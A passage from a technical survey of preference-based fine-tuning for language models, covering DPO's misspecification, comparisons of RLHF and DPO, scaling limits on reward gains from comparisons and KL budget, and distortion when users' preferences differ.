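The gains on a chat dataset were smaller, about three to four percentage points. When GPT-4.1 nano both labeled the comparisons and judged the summaries, three rounds raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

These runs provide little evidence about importance weighting itself, because Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 to control their variance. That turns a weight of 13,800 into 1.01. Powers of up to 0.03 gave no clear improvement over 0.001.

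Much of the gain came from another change, which was to measure the KL penalty after each round from the latest policy instead of π_ref, since the refitted reward model should be accurate near the latest policy. In a test with one random seed, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% in two rounds and 71.7% in three. The test did not include a refit without weights, so it cannot separate the effect of the weights from the effect of retraining the reward model. Standard RLHF with a smaller λ also improved but did not match the full method, so a weaker penalty does not fully explain the gain.

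### How pair counts determine what DPO learns

DPO's implied reward, λ log(π/π_ref), can only take forms that the policy class allows. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that, with unlimited comparisons, DPO chooses the implied reward r that minimizes

Σ n(x, y) · KL(P_true(x beats y) ‖ P_r(x beats y)).

The sum runs over pairs of responses, and n(x, y) is the number of times raters compared that pair. DPO therefore projects the true reward onto the rewards the policy class can express, weighting each pair by how often it was compared. If the class can express the true reward, every term can be zero at once, so the counts do not matter. Otherwise, fitting one pair well can require fitting another badly.

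Their example has three responses, x₁, x₂ and x₃, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy is uniform, and the learned policy has a single parameter θ that gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Making x₁ more likely relative to x₃ therefore makes x₂ less likely relative to x₃ by the same factor. Up to a constant, the implied rewards are λθ, −λθ and 0.

The three pairs pull θ in different directions. Comparisons of x₁ with x₃ fit best at λθ = 1, those of x₁ with x₂ at −0.5, and those of x₂ with x₃ at −2. DPO moves θ in the wrong direction when

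n(x₁, x₃) > 2·n(x₁, x₂) + 1.65·n(x₂, x₃).

The table shows the outcomes at λ = 1. Where one pair has 90% of the comparisons, the other two have 5% each.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref, before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, 90% x₁ against x₃ | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| DPO, equal counts | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| DPO, 90% x₂ against x₃ | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 1.63 |
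| RLHF with exact rewards | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.42 |

In the second row, DPO makes the best response half as likely as before, even though the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited. In the fourth row, DPO gets more reward than RLHF only by moving further from π_ref, and it does slightly worse on the KL-penalized objective.

Independent samples from the uniform π_ref would give equal counts, so the failure in this example comes from the mismatch between μ and π_ref. A moderate mismatch, with B only about 1, is enough to cause it. DPO lowers the average reward if μ produces x₂ less than 12% of the time and the other two responses equally often.

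Song and colleagues' global coverage condition does not prevent this. Here π_ref gives every response a probability of one third, so C_glo is only 3, but the error of the implied rewards cannot reach zero.

RLHF would avoid this DPO failure if its reward model could represent all three rewards, because it would learn them from any mix of pairs and then choose the best available θ. If the reward model had the same restriction as the policy, RLHF would fail in the same way.

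### An attempted repair

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number δ(x) to the implied reward of each response in the data. These numbers can absorb the part of the true reward that the policy class cannot express. If they were unrestricted, they could also absorb the part that should change the policy, so AuxDPO requires that

E_π_ref[δ(x)·∇log π_ref(x)] = 0,

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters. Adding such a δ to the reward does not change the RLHF solution when λ is large.

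In the three-response example, the condition means δ(x₁) = δ(x₂). The only exact fit then has λθ = −0.5, regardless of the pair counts. RLHF also gives this value for large λ. At λ = 1, the approximation is rough, and AuxDPO's average reward is 1.20, compared with 1.42 for RLHF.

In practice, AuxDPO estimates the expectation from the responses in the dataset. This estimate is correct if the responses came from π_ref. If they came from a different distribution μ, the condition changes, so AuxDPO's correction may be least reliable where the pair counts are most distorted.

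Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on comparisons made from MMLU-Pro's correct and incorrect answers, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. AuxDPO also had a clear advantage when they trained only a small part of the network, which is consistent with limited policy classes causing the problem. The main experiments did not include RLHF with a separate reward model.

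### Comparing RLHF and DPO under model limits

Neither method is better in general. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares them on the KL-penalized objective with unlimited comparisons of responses sampled from π_ref.

| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the optimal policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both reach the optimum |
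| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy, and DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum, and RLHF can do worse |
| No | No | They tie if both classes express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

Their example for the second row is equivalent to the same one-parameter policy with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0. At λ = 0.1, RLHF puts almost all probability on one of the two good responses, which raises the average reward from 0.67 to nearly 1. DPO stays at the uniform policy for every λ, because comparisons of x₁ with x₃ raise θ exactly as much as comparisons of x₂ with x₃ lower it.

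Here a mismatch would help DPO. If 90% of comparisons were between x₁ and x₃, DPO would also give x₁ almost all the probability at λ = 0.1. The same counts made the policy worse in Gopalan and colleagues' example, so a developer cannot tell which pair counts are safe without knowing something about the true rewards.

Fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses can also help. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which DPO with such comparisons beats both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the reward and policy classes are both too limited and express the same rewards. Like importance weighting, this method fits the reward on responses the current policy produces, but it uses new judgements instead of large weights. In another case, where only the policy class is too limited, DPO still does worse than RLHF even with fresh comparisons.

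It isn't obvious which row describes real systems. InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy, which suggests that the reward class may be the weaker one. Shi and colleagues argue that policies are more often inadequate, because a policy has a harder function to learn. A policy must account for everything π_ref might write afterwards to choose the first word of a response well, while a reward model only has to score the finished text.

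The difference between the reward and policy classes can matter even when both are adequate. In a task with two-token responses, Shi and colleagues let the reward of the first token depend on only k of d features. A reward model can use this sparsity, and a practical estimator for it has error of order √(k log d/n). DPO's error is at least of order d/n, because the effect of the second token makes the policy's parameters depend on many features.

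The first rate is better only while n is below about d²/(k log d). With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, this threshold is about a million comparisons, ignoring constants. An estimator that is harder to compute achieves a rate of k log d/n, which is better at any n.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, using another model of the same size as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers and the reward model by training only its last layers. The results matched the second and third rows of the table. When both were weak, a gap remained, which they attributed to an especially poor reward model. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models learned more efficiently than DPO's implied rewards did.

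### Deliberately corrupted reference policies

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the two methods differ even without limits on the model classes. According to their theorem, they optimize equivalent objectives only if, for every pair in which raters prefer x to y,

log(π_ref(x)/π_ref(y)) > −(r_true(x) − r_true(y))/λ.

This condition means the optimal RLHF policy gives x a higher probability than y. It fails in the sky-color example at λ = 1, where the optimal policy gives the muddled explanation 38% of the time and the clear one 34%.

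But DPO with unlimited comparisons has the same solution there. Raters choose the muddled explanation in 27% of its comparisons with the clear one, so the expected loss rises again if the policy favors the clear one too strongly. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO's loss always falls as the preference for x grows, which is true only if raters choose x every time. Shi and colleagues' equivalence result for adequate classes also needs no such condition on π_ref.

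The argument is more relevant to finite datasets in which raters judge each pair once, because each pair then has only one recorded winner. Training on the same data similarly pushes a flexible reward model toward exaggerated reward differences, so this effect alone does not distinguish DPO from RLHF.

The experiments still show how DPO performs with a poor reference policy. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of a preference dataset. They used this model as π_ref and trained it on the remaining comparisons. They compared DPO with their method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a margin to DPO's loss so the policy must favor the preferred response more strongly.

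| Data used to corrupt π_ref | Pairs that violate the condition | DPO win rate | CPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

The win rates are length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. CPO did much better than DPO with all three corrupted references, but the corruption still hurt its performance. With the original π_ref and the same judge, CPO scored 34.0%. Yang and colleagues report DPO's score with the original π_ref only under an older judge, so the size of DPO's decline is unclear.

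Even the original model violated the condition on 45.5% of pairs at λ = 0.1. The log-probability differences between paired responses had a standard deviation of about 47, while the average reward correction was 0.2. Differences that large probably reflect response length more than quality, because longer responses usually have much lower probabilities.

The corruption made π_ref worse and changed its relation to μ, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of mismatch. It also includes no RLHF run with a separate reward model. The result supports adding a margin to DPO when the reference policy is poor, but it does not show that RLHF would have done better.

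### Using a known sampling policy to reduce variance

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, accept that the preference model is wrong and try to fit it with less noise. Their method, VRPO, works both for RLHF with a separate reward model and for DPO. It first trains a more flexible auxiliary model to predict raters' choices. The main model then minimizes

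(loss on the real choices) − (predicted loss on the same pairs) + (predicted loss on new pairs),

where the auxiliary model supplies the predictions and the new pairs come from the policy that generated the data. The last two terms cancel on average, but subtracting the predicted loss removes much of the random variation in the first term.

Ye and colleagues prove that when the main model is misspecified, VRPO reduces the variance of the fitted parameters and the suboptimality of the trained policy. It does not change the suboptimality that would remain with unlimited data. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, evaluators preferred 77–81% of VRPO's responses to those of the baselines.

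Ye and colleagues call the sampling policy the reference policy, but if the two differ, the new pairs must come from the sampling policy, μ. Otherwise the last two terms no longer cancel, and a misspecified model converges to a different fit. In principle, a developer could deliberately draw the new pairs from the current policy. With an accurate auxiliary model, the main model would then fit the current policy's responses, as in importance weighting but without density ratios. However, the auxiliary model would have to predict choices accurately on responses that raters had seldom compared.

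## How reward gains grow with comparisons and KL budget

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on how much a policy's true reward can improve with n comparisons and a KL budget of τ. In its model, the largest possible gain grows like the square root of τ or of log n, whichever is smaller. Estimation bounds show how quickly a reward model's errors shrink as comparisons accumulate, but they do not directly show how much the trained policy can improve or what KL budget suits a given n. The paper builds on curves that researchers at OpenAI measured in 2022.

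### The overoptimization curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

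They optimized with PPO and with best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from π_ref and keeps the one with the highest fitted reward. Its KL divergence from π_ref is at most log N − (N−1)/N, or about 5.9 for N = 1,000. With both methods, the true reward first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gain by

c₁·√KL − c₂·KL for best-of-N, and √KL·(c₁ − c₂·log √KL) for PPO,

with different constants for each method. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

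Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, as in the earlier example of a reward model that overrated long responses. A KL penalty did not improve the true reward at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this could depend on their settings.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons helped every model. Using four times as many comparisons gave a large improvement, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of comparisons, so a developer cannot use their curves to work out how much divergence a given dataset can support.

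### Where the square root comes from

We can explain the initial rise by supposing that the rewards of responses from π_ref follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_R. Multiplying π_ref by exp(r/λ) then raises the average reward by σ_R²/λ, at a KL divergence of σ_R²/(2λ²), so the gain equals σ_R·√(2KL).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that if rewards under π_ref have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, no policy, however it is trained, can raise expected reward by more than σ_R·√(2KL). With heavier tails, the limit can grow in proportion to the KL divergence, because π_ref produces very high-reward responses more often.

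Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for any reward distribution. The optimal policy π for KL weight λ gains

λ·(KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π)).

In the sky-color example with λ = 1, the two divergences are 0.297 and 0.268, which add up to the gain of about 0.56. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' formula agrees exactly with the square-root law for normally distributed rewards, although they say it disproves the law. In their experiments on safety and summarization, best-of-N came close to the theoretical limit, while PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, stayed well below it.

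All these formulas apply to a given reward function, however it was obtained, so they put no limit on what a developer can gain from a small dataset.

### A limit that includes the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues model a large collection of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_R. Each response independently suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer picks n pairs for raters to compare, without knowing the rewards or the future prompt. The reference policy does not depend on the rewards, so it achieves the average reward. The trained policy can depend on the comparisons and the prompt, and may diverge from π_ref by up to τ on average.

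Since the rewards are independent, comparing two responses gives no information about a third that raters never saw. The model allows generalization only through p, the probability that a compared response is also useful for a new prompt.

Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain over the reference policy is at most

σ_R·√(2·min{τ, log(1 + 2pn)}).

The proof has separate arguments for τ and n. To shorten them, we standardize the reward R to have mean 0 and standard deviation σ_R = 1. G denotes the gain.

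The first argument uses the KL budget. For any quantity f, the identity that gave the exact solution of RLHF implies that

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_π_ref[e^f].

Take f = tR for some t > 0, where R is the reward of the chosen response, and average over rewards, comparisons and prompts as well. The two policies face the same rewards, comparisons and prompts, so the divergence between the two overall distributions is just the average divergence between the policies, which is at most τ. Under π_ref the choice is independent of the rewards, so E[e^(tR)] is at most e^(t²/2), the value for a standard normal variable. Therefore tG ≤ τ + t²/2, or

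G ≤ τ/t + t/2.

Choosing t = √(2τ) gives G ≤ √(2τ).

The second argument uses the number of comparisons. The n comparisons involve at most 2n different responses, and every other response has an expected reward of 0 whatever the raters chose. The policy can therefore do no better than the average of Z, the highest reward among the compared responses that suit the prompt, or 0 if none of them has a positive reward. An exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, and each of the 2n responses suits the prompt with probability p. Hence

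e^(t·E[Z]) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pn·e^(t²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pn)·e^(t²/2).

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pn)/t + t/2, and minimizing the right side over t gives G ≤ √(2·log(1 + 2pn)).

Both arguments hold whether raters are consistent or follow the Bradley–Terry model, for any reward model and any reference policy that does not depend on the rewards. The second would hold even if raters reported the exact reward of all 2n responses, which would give the developer more information than comparisons do.

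### How close a policy can come

To show that the limit has roughly the right form, Aouad and colleagues construct a favorable case. They take m responses, where m is √(2n) rounded down, and have raters compare every pair, which takes at most n comparisons. If the raters are consistent, these comparisons reveal the complete ranking. The reference policy chooses uniformly among whichever of the m responses suit the prompt.

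The trained policy draws about e^τ of these suitable responses at random and returns the highest-ranked one. Choosing the best of k equally likely responses produces a KL divergence of at most log k, so the policy stays within the budget. Its gain approaches √(2τ) standard deviations when τ is large and the number of suitable responses is larger still. If fewer than e^τ responses suit the prompt, the policy returns the highest-ranked of them, and its gain approaches √(2·log(p√(2n))).

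With noisy raters, the policy ranks each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins. The errors in this ranking become negligible as m grows, but the proof's bound on the loss they cause is very loose. If the log-odds of a rater's choice equal the difference in reward, and rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the bound falls below one standard deviation only at about 10^35 compared responses. The ranking should work with far fewer. With 1,414 responses, each is in 1,413 comparisons, so the standard error of its share of wins is at most 1.3 percentage points.

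### What a thousandfold increase in comparisons adds

The table shows the limits for p = 0.1, with gains in standard deviations. The last column is the average gain in the construction with consistent raters and no limit on τ.

| Comparisons n | log(1 + 2pn) | Upper limit on the gain | Gain in the construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
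| 1,000,000 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 |

A thousandfold increase in comparisons raises the upper limit by only 1.7 standard deviations, and raising it by the same amount again would take a further increase of about 17,000 times. Growth is slow because more comparisons raise the limit only by producing rarer and better responses, and the best of many normal draws improves slowly. The same thousandfold increase would reduce standard errors in reward estimation by a factor of about 32.

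Aouad and colleagues describe their upper and lower limits as differing by a factor of √2, which is true for very large n if p stays fixed. In the table, the limits differ by a factor of almost 2 even at a million comparisons.

Part of the difference comes from fixing all the pairs in advance. Suppose every response suits the prompt, raters are consistent, and the developer can choose each pair after seeing earlier results. A knockout tournament with a million comparisons then finds the best of 1,000,001 responses, which is on average 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. Comparing all pairs among 1,414 responses also takes about a million comparisons, but the best response is on average only about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean.

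Aouad and colleagues advise that τ should grow like log(pn). With a smaller budget, the developer gives up reward that the comparisons could support, and with a larger one, they warn, the policy may overoptimize. Their theorem supports only the claim about smaller budgets. Their lower limit uses a reward model that scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. For any policy, the average of these scores is an unbiased estimate of the true reward, so a larger budget can never make the optimized policy worse on average. With this reward model, true reward should therefore level off as the budget grows, rather than fall as Gao and colleagues observed.

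True reward falls only if the reward model has errors that optimization can exploit. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs problems in which best-of-N's loss is at least about 0.17·ε·√N, where ε is the reward model's error, so quadrupling N doubles this minimum loss. Such errors are a good reason to cap τ, but the right cap then depends on both n and how the reward model fails. A developer would also have to estimate p, which has no direct counterpart in a real dataset.

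### Testing the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with n in a larger version of the 2022 experiment. They used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and fitted reward models starting from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts from a public dataset of chatbot conversations, they sampled 600 responses from the reference policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and divided them into 300 pairs, giving up to 300,000 comparisons in total.

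They optimized against each reward model in two ways, using 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each. The first was best-of-N with N up to 8,192, which reaches a KL divergence of about 8. The second reweighted the sampled responses by the exponential of the fitted reward, which approximates the exact solution of KL-penalized RLHF. For each dataset size n, they recorded the highest average true reward at any optimization strength, then fitted a straight line in some function of n to these peaks.

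The table gives the share of variance explained (R²) when the researchers reweighted responses. The noisy labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and about a third of them differ from the consistent labels.

| Reward model | Labels | √log n | log n | √n | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Consistent | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
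| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4 billion | Consistent | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Best-of-N gave similar results, with an R² of 0.992 for √log n in the smallest reward model with consistent labels. The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to n or √n between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It barely separates √log n from log n, because the two functions have almost the same shape over that range. If they match at both ends, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. The difference in fit was not statistically significant for the smallest reward model, but with consistent labels, tests on the two larger models favored √log n.

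The good fit is also weaker evidence for the theoretical model than it seems. Each response appeared in only one pair, and in the theoretical model this design could never produce a gain above 0.56 standard deviations, however many pairs were compared. A comparison shows only that the winner is the better of two random responses, which gives it an expected reward of 0.56, and no other comparison adds information about it. The observed growth must therefore come from the reward model's ability to generalize across responses and prompts, which the theory reduces to the single number p. The slow growth is a useful empirical finding, but something other than the proof's mechanism may cause it.

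The researchers also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, always with 300 pairs each, so the curve does not show the effect of more comparisons on the same prompts. They trained the reward model for one pass in batches of 600, so the number of updates grew with the dataset, from one to 500. Gao and colleagues found that repeated passes did not help, which suggests that the number of updates matters less than the data, but their models were much older.

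The analysis covers how high the peaks are but not the divergence at which they occur, so it does not test the advice that τ should grow like log(pn). The researchers located each peak using the gold model's scores on the evaluation prompts, which a developer with only human comparisons would not have. They also did not train any policies, so RLHF may gain less from the same comparisons if PPO and GRPO fall short of best-of-N, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues found.

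Real rewards need not be normally distributed either. For four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores were skewed towards low values, so very good responses were rarer than a normal distribution would imply.

### When π_ref rarely produces the compared responses

Neither the experiment nor the lower limit involves a mismatch between μ and π_ref. The experiment drew its compared pairs from the reference policy, and π_ref in the lower-limit construction puts all its probability on compared responses whenever any of them suits the prompt. The upper limit holds for every reward-blind reference policy, but it may be far too high when π_ref rarely produces the responses raters compared.

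The size of this effect follows from the same model, although Aouad and colleagues do not derive it. Let S be the set of compared responses that suit the prompt, and suppose the trained policy π produces only responses in S. Its divergence then splits into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = log(1/π_ref(S)) + KL(π ‖ π_ref restricted to S).

The restricted policy is π_ref with all responses outside S removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to add up to one. This divides each probability by π_ref(S), which produces the first term. Since the second term is never negative, moving onto the compared responses costs at least log(1/π_ref(S)) before the policy has used any information about which of them are better. Applying the first argument of the proof to what is left of the budget limits the gain to

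√(2·(τ − log(1/π_ref(S)))) standard deviations.

A policy can also move only partly onto S. If it places a share w of its probability there, whatever the raters chose, the cost of the move is

w·log(w/π_ref(S)) + (1 − w)·log((1 − w)/(1 − π_ref(S))).

If c(w) denotes this amount, the gain is at most √(2w·(τ − c(w))). The table shows this limit for τ = 8 at the best w, assuming n is large enough not to matter.

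| Probability of S under π_ref | KL cost of moving entirely onto S | Upper limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 1.6 |

If π_ref gives the compared responses a probability of 0.0001, the limit on the gain is half as high as without a mismatch. More comparisons of the same kinds of response do not restore the limit, but a larger τ can. Instead of matching log(pn), as advised, τ would have to match log(pn) + log(1/π_ref(S)). Raising τ is risky with a real reward model, because it also gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model's errors. Since π_ref(S) is at least e^(−B)·μ(S), where B is the mismatch, moving onto S uses at most B more of the KL budget than it would if π_ref were equal to μ.

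Taken literally, this calculation is too pessimistic for language models. Any long response has a tiny probability even under the model that wrote it, so the required KL budget would be enormous even without a mismatch. S is better understood as the kinds of response that the comparisons help to judge, and a reward model that generalizes well makes this set much larger. NVIDIA's reward models improved Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct although they had learned from other models' responses. The required KL budget matters most when raters mainly compared responses with qualities that π_ref almost never produces, such as a level of expertise it lacks. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) similarly argues that post-training and best-of-N can succeed only if the pretrained model already gives good responses enough probability.

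A developer can avoid much of this loss by collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses. From their fitted curve for PPO, Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting training into k equal steps, and refitting the reward model on fresh comparisons before each, raises the final true reward by c₂·√KL·log k. This estimate assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the √KL values from each round add up. They did not test either assumption over repeated rounds.

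## What comparisons can reveal when users disagree

The results so far mostly assume that raters share one true reward. In the model that Gölz and colleagues use to define distortion, each user instead has a separate utility function u, with values between 0 and 1, and makes Bradley–Terry choices from it. A newly chosen user judges each pair, and the developer draws both responses independently from μ. With unlimited data, the developer learns the win rate of every pair,

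p(x beats y) = E_u[σ(β(u(x) − u(y)))],

where E_u averages over users. The goal is a high average utility, U(x) = E_u[u(x)].

RLHF fits one reward function to everyone's choices. Without a KL constraint, it then always chooses the response with the highest fitted reward. The reference policy doesn't affect that choice, so any loss comes from what the comparisons leave out or from how RLHF combines them.

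### Win rates and the strength of preferences

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. RLHF would teach the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which would benefit most users slightly but greatly harm the students who depend on the grant.

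If a single user judged the same pair many times, the consistency of their choices would show how strong their preference was. Pooling many users' choices hides the strength of each user's preference. Suppose β = 4.6, so that a user picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time. If every user is indifferent between a and b, then a wins half of its comparisons with b. It also wins half if 19% of users have utility 1 for a and 0 for b, while the other 81% have utility 0 for a and 0.1 for b, because the first group picks a 99% of the time and the second group 39% of the time. But in this second case, the average utility is 0.19 for a and 0.08 for b.

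This could not happen if choice probabilities were linear in the utility gap, because the average choice probability would depend only on the average gap. But the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. In the example, the minority's gap is ten times the majority's, but it moves the choice probability only 4.3 times as far from one half. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that any nonlinear choice curve causes the same problem, even with only two responses.

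According to *The Sign Estimator* (2025), when rewards are linear in the features of a response, RLHF recovers a weighted average of users' preferences. Each user's weight is the average slope of the logistic curve at that user's reward gaps. The slope falls from 0.25 at a gap of zero to 0.01 at a gap of 4.6, so users with strong preferences get less weight.

Halpern and colleagues report that many developers discard even more information by replacing several raters' judgements of a pair with the majority's choice. A response that wins 51% of its comparisons with another then looks the same as one that wins 99%.

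### The linearization lemma

Win rates still put limits on average utilities. Gölz and colleagues derive these limits from two slopes of the logistic curve:

L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

L is the slope of the tangent at a gap of zero, and ℓ is the slope of the chord from there to the largest possible gap. For gaps between 0 and β, the curve lies below the tangent and above the chord. For negative gaps, it lies above the tangent and below the chord. The linearization lemma states that, for any two responses,

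β(ℓ·U(x) − L·U(y)) ≤ p(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ β(L·U(x) − ℓ·U(y)).

To prove the upper bound, take one user. If u(x) ≥ u(y), the tangent gives

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) − 1/2 ≤ βL(u(x) − u(y)) ≤ β(L·u(x) − ℓ·u(y)).

The last step holds because ℓ ≤ L and utilities are not negative. If u(x) < u(y), the chord gives

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) − 1/2 ≤ βℓ(u(x) − u(y)) ≤ β(L·u(x) − ℓ·u(y)),

for the same reason. Averaging over users gives the upper bound. Swapping x and y gives the lower bound, since the two win rates add up to one.

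Let κ be the ratio of the slopes:

κ = L/ℓ = (β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the lemma implies that U(x) ≥ U(y)/κ, however much users disagree. At β = 4.6, κ is about 2.34, so x has at least 43% of y's average utility.

### A lower bound for every method

No method that sees one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below κ. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population like the one in the two-response example. Suppose there are m responses. A minority has utility 1 for response a and 0 for all the others, while the majority has utility 0 for a and a small utility ε for each of the others. The minority's share q makes the two groups cancel out:

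q·(σ(β) − 1/2) = (1 − q)·(σ(βε) − 1/2).

(The published proof lists the minority's share for both groups, but its calculations use the correct shares.)

Response a now wins exactly half of its comparisons with each other response. The others also win half of their comparisons among themselves, because every user is indifferent between them. The data therefore look like fair coin flips whichever response is the special one. For any method, at least one of the m responses has a probability of at most 1/m of being chosen, and that response could be a. With b as any of the others, the ratio of average utilities is

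U(a)/U(b) = q/((1 − q)ε) = (σ(βε) − 1/2)/(ε·(σ(β) − 1/2)).

As ε shrinks, σ(βε) − 1/2 approaches βε/4, so the ratio approaches κ. The table shows this for β = 4.6.

| Majority's utility ε | Minority's share | U(a) | U(b) | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 43% | 0.43 | 0.23 | 1.85 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 0.19 | 0.08 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 2.3% | 0.023 | 0.010 | 2.34 | 0.013 |

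The ratio is worst when a small minority cares about one response and nobody else cares much about any of them, so the absolute loss is small. Reaching the full bound also requires many responses. In this example, guessing at random has a distortion of 1.40 with two responses and 2.07 with ten.

For large β, κ is close to β/2, so the worst case gets worse as users become more consistent. Inconsistent choices help show how strong a preference is. If users always chose the response they preferred, even by a tiny margin, a mild preference would look the same as a strong one. Earlier research on voting assumed such users and found that the unavoidable distortion grows at least as fast as √m, even for randomized rules. With Bradley–Terry choices, the bound does not depend on m, and NLHF achieves it exactly.

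At the other extreme, κ approaches 1 as β approaches 0. But at β = 0.1, users pick the best possible response over the worst only 52.5% of the time, so the developer would need far more comparisons to learn anything.

### More than one comparison per user

If users make several comparisons each, a method could look for patterns within each user's choices. Gölz and colleagues therefore need an extra condition for their lower bound, which is that the method gives a Condorcet loser a probability of at most 1/m. A Condorcet loser is a response that loses most of its comparisons with every other response. Raising the majority's utility for the other responses slightly above ε turns response *a* into a Condorcet loser, while its average utility remains almost κ times theirs.

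RLHF meets this condition. A Condorcet loser wins less than half of its comparisons overall, so some other response has a higher Borda score and, as shown below, a higher fitted reward. Collecting more comparisons from each user does not help here, because RLHF ignores who made which choice.

A method that tracks which user made each comparison can do better. In the population with ε = 0.1, suppose each user compares a with two of the other responses and makes the two choices independently. Then 31% of users pick a both times, compared with 25% for any other response in its place, so the method can identify a as the special response.

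Two comparisons per user do not show whether a is the best response or the worst. In the reverse population, the minority has utility 0 for a and 1 for the others, while the majority has utility 0.1 for a and 0 for the others. As in the first population, 31% of users pick a both times, but a now has less than half the average utility of the others. A third comparison would distinguish the two populations, because 23% of users would pick a all three times in the first and 19% in the reverse.

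Halpern and colleagues describe research in which two comparisons per user reveal the whole distribution of preferences under certain structural conditions, which must exclude the two populations above. Halpern and colleagues also mention other sources of information, such as asking users to choose the best of three responses or recording how long they take to decide.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) use two comparisons from the same user to approximately correct DPO's loss. If every type of user judges every pair, the researchers can also construct a loss that leads to the policy with the best average reward, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no loss of this kind can use the other pairs, and conclude that a developer who wants to use all the data must train a separate reward model for each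 type of user.

### Why fitted rewards follow Borda scores

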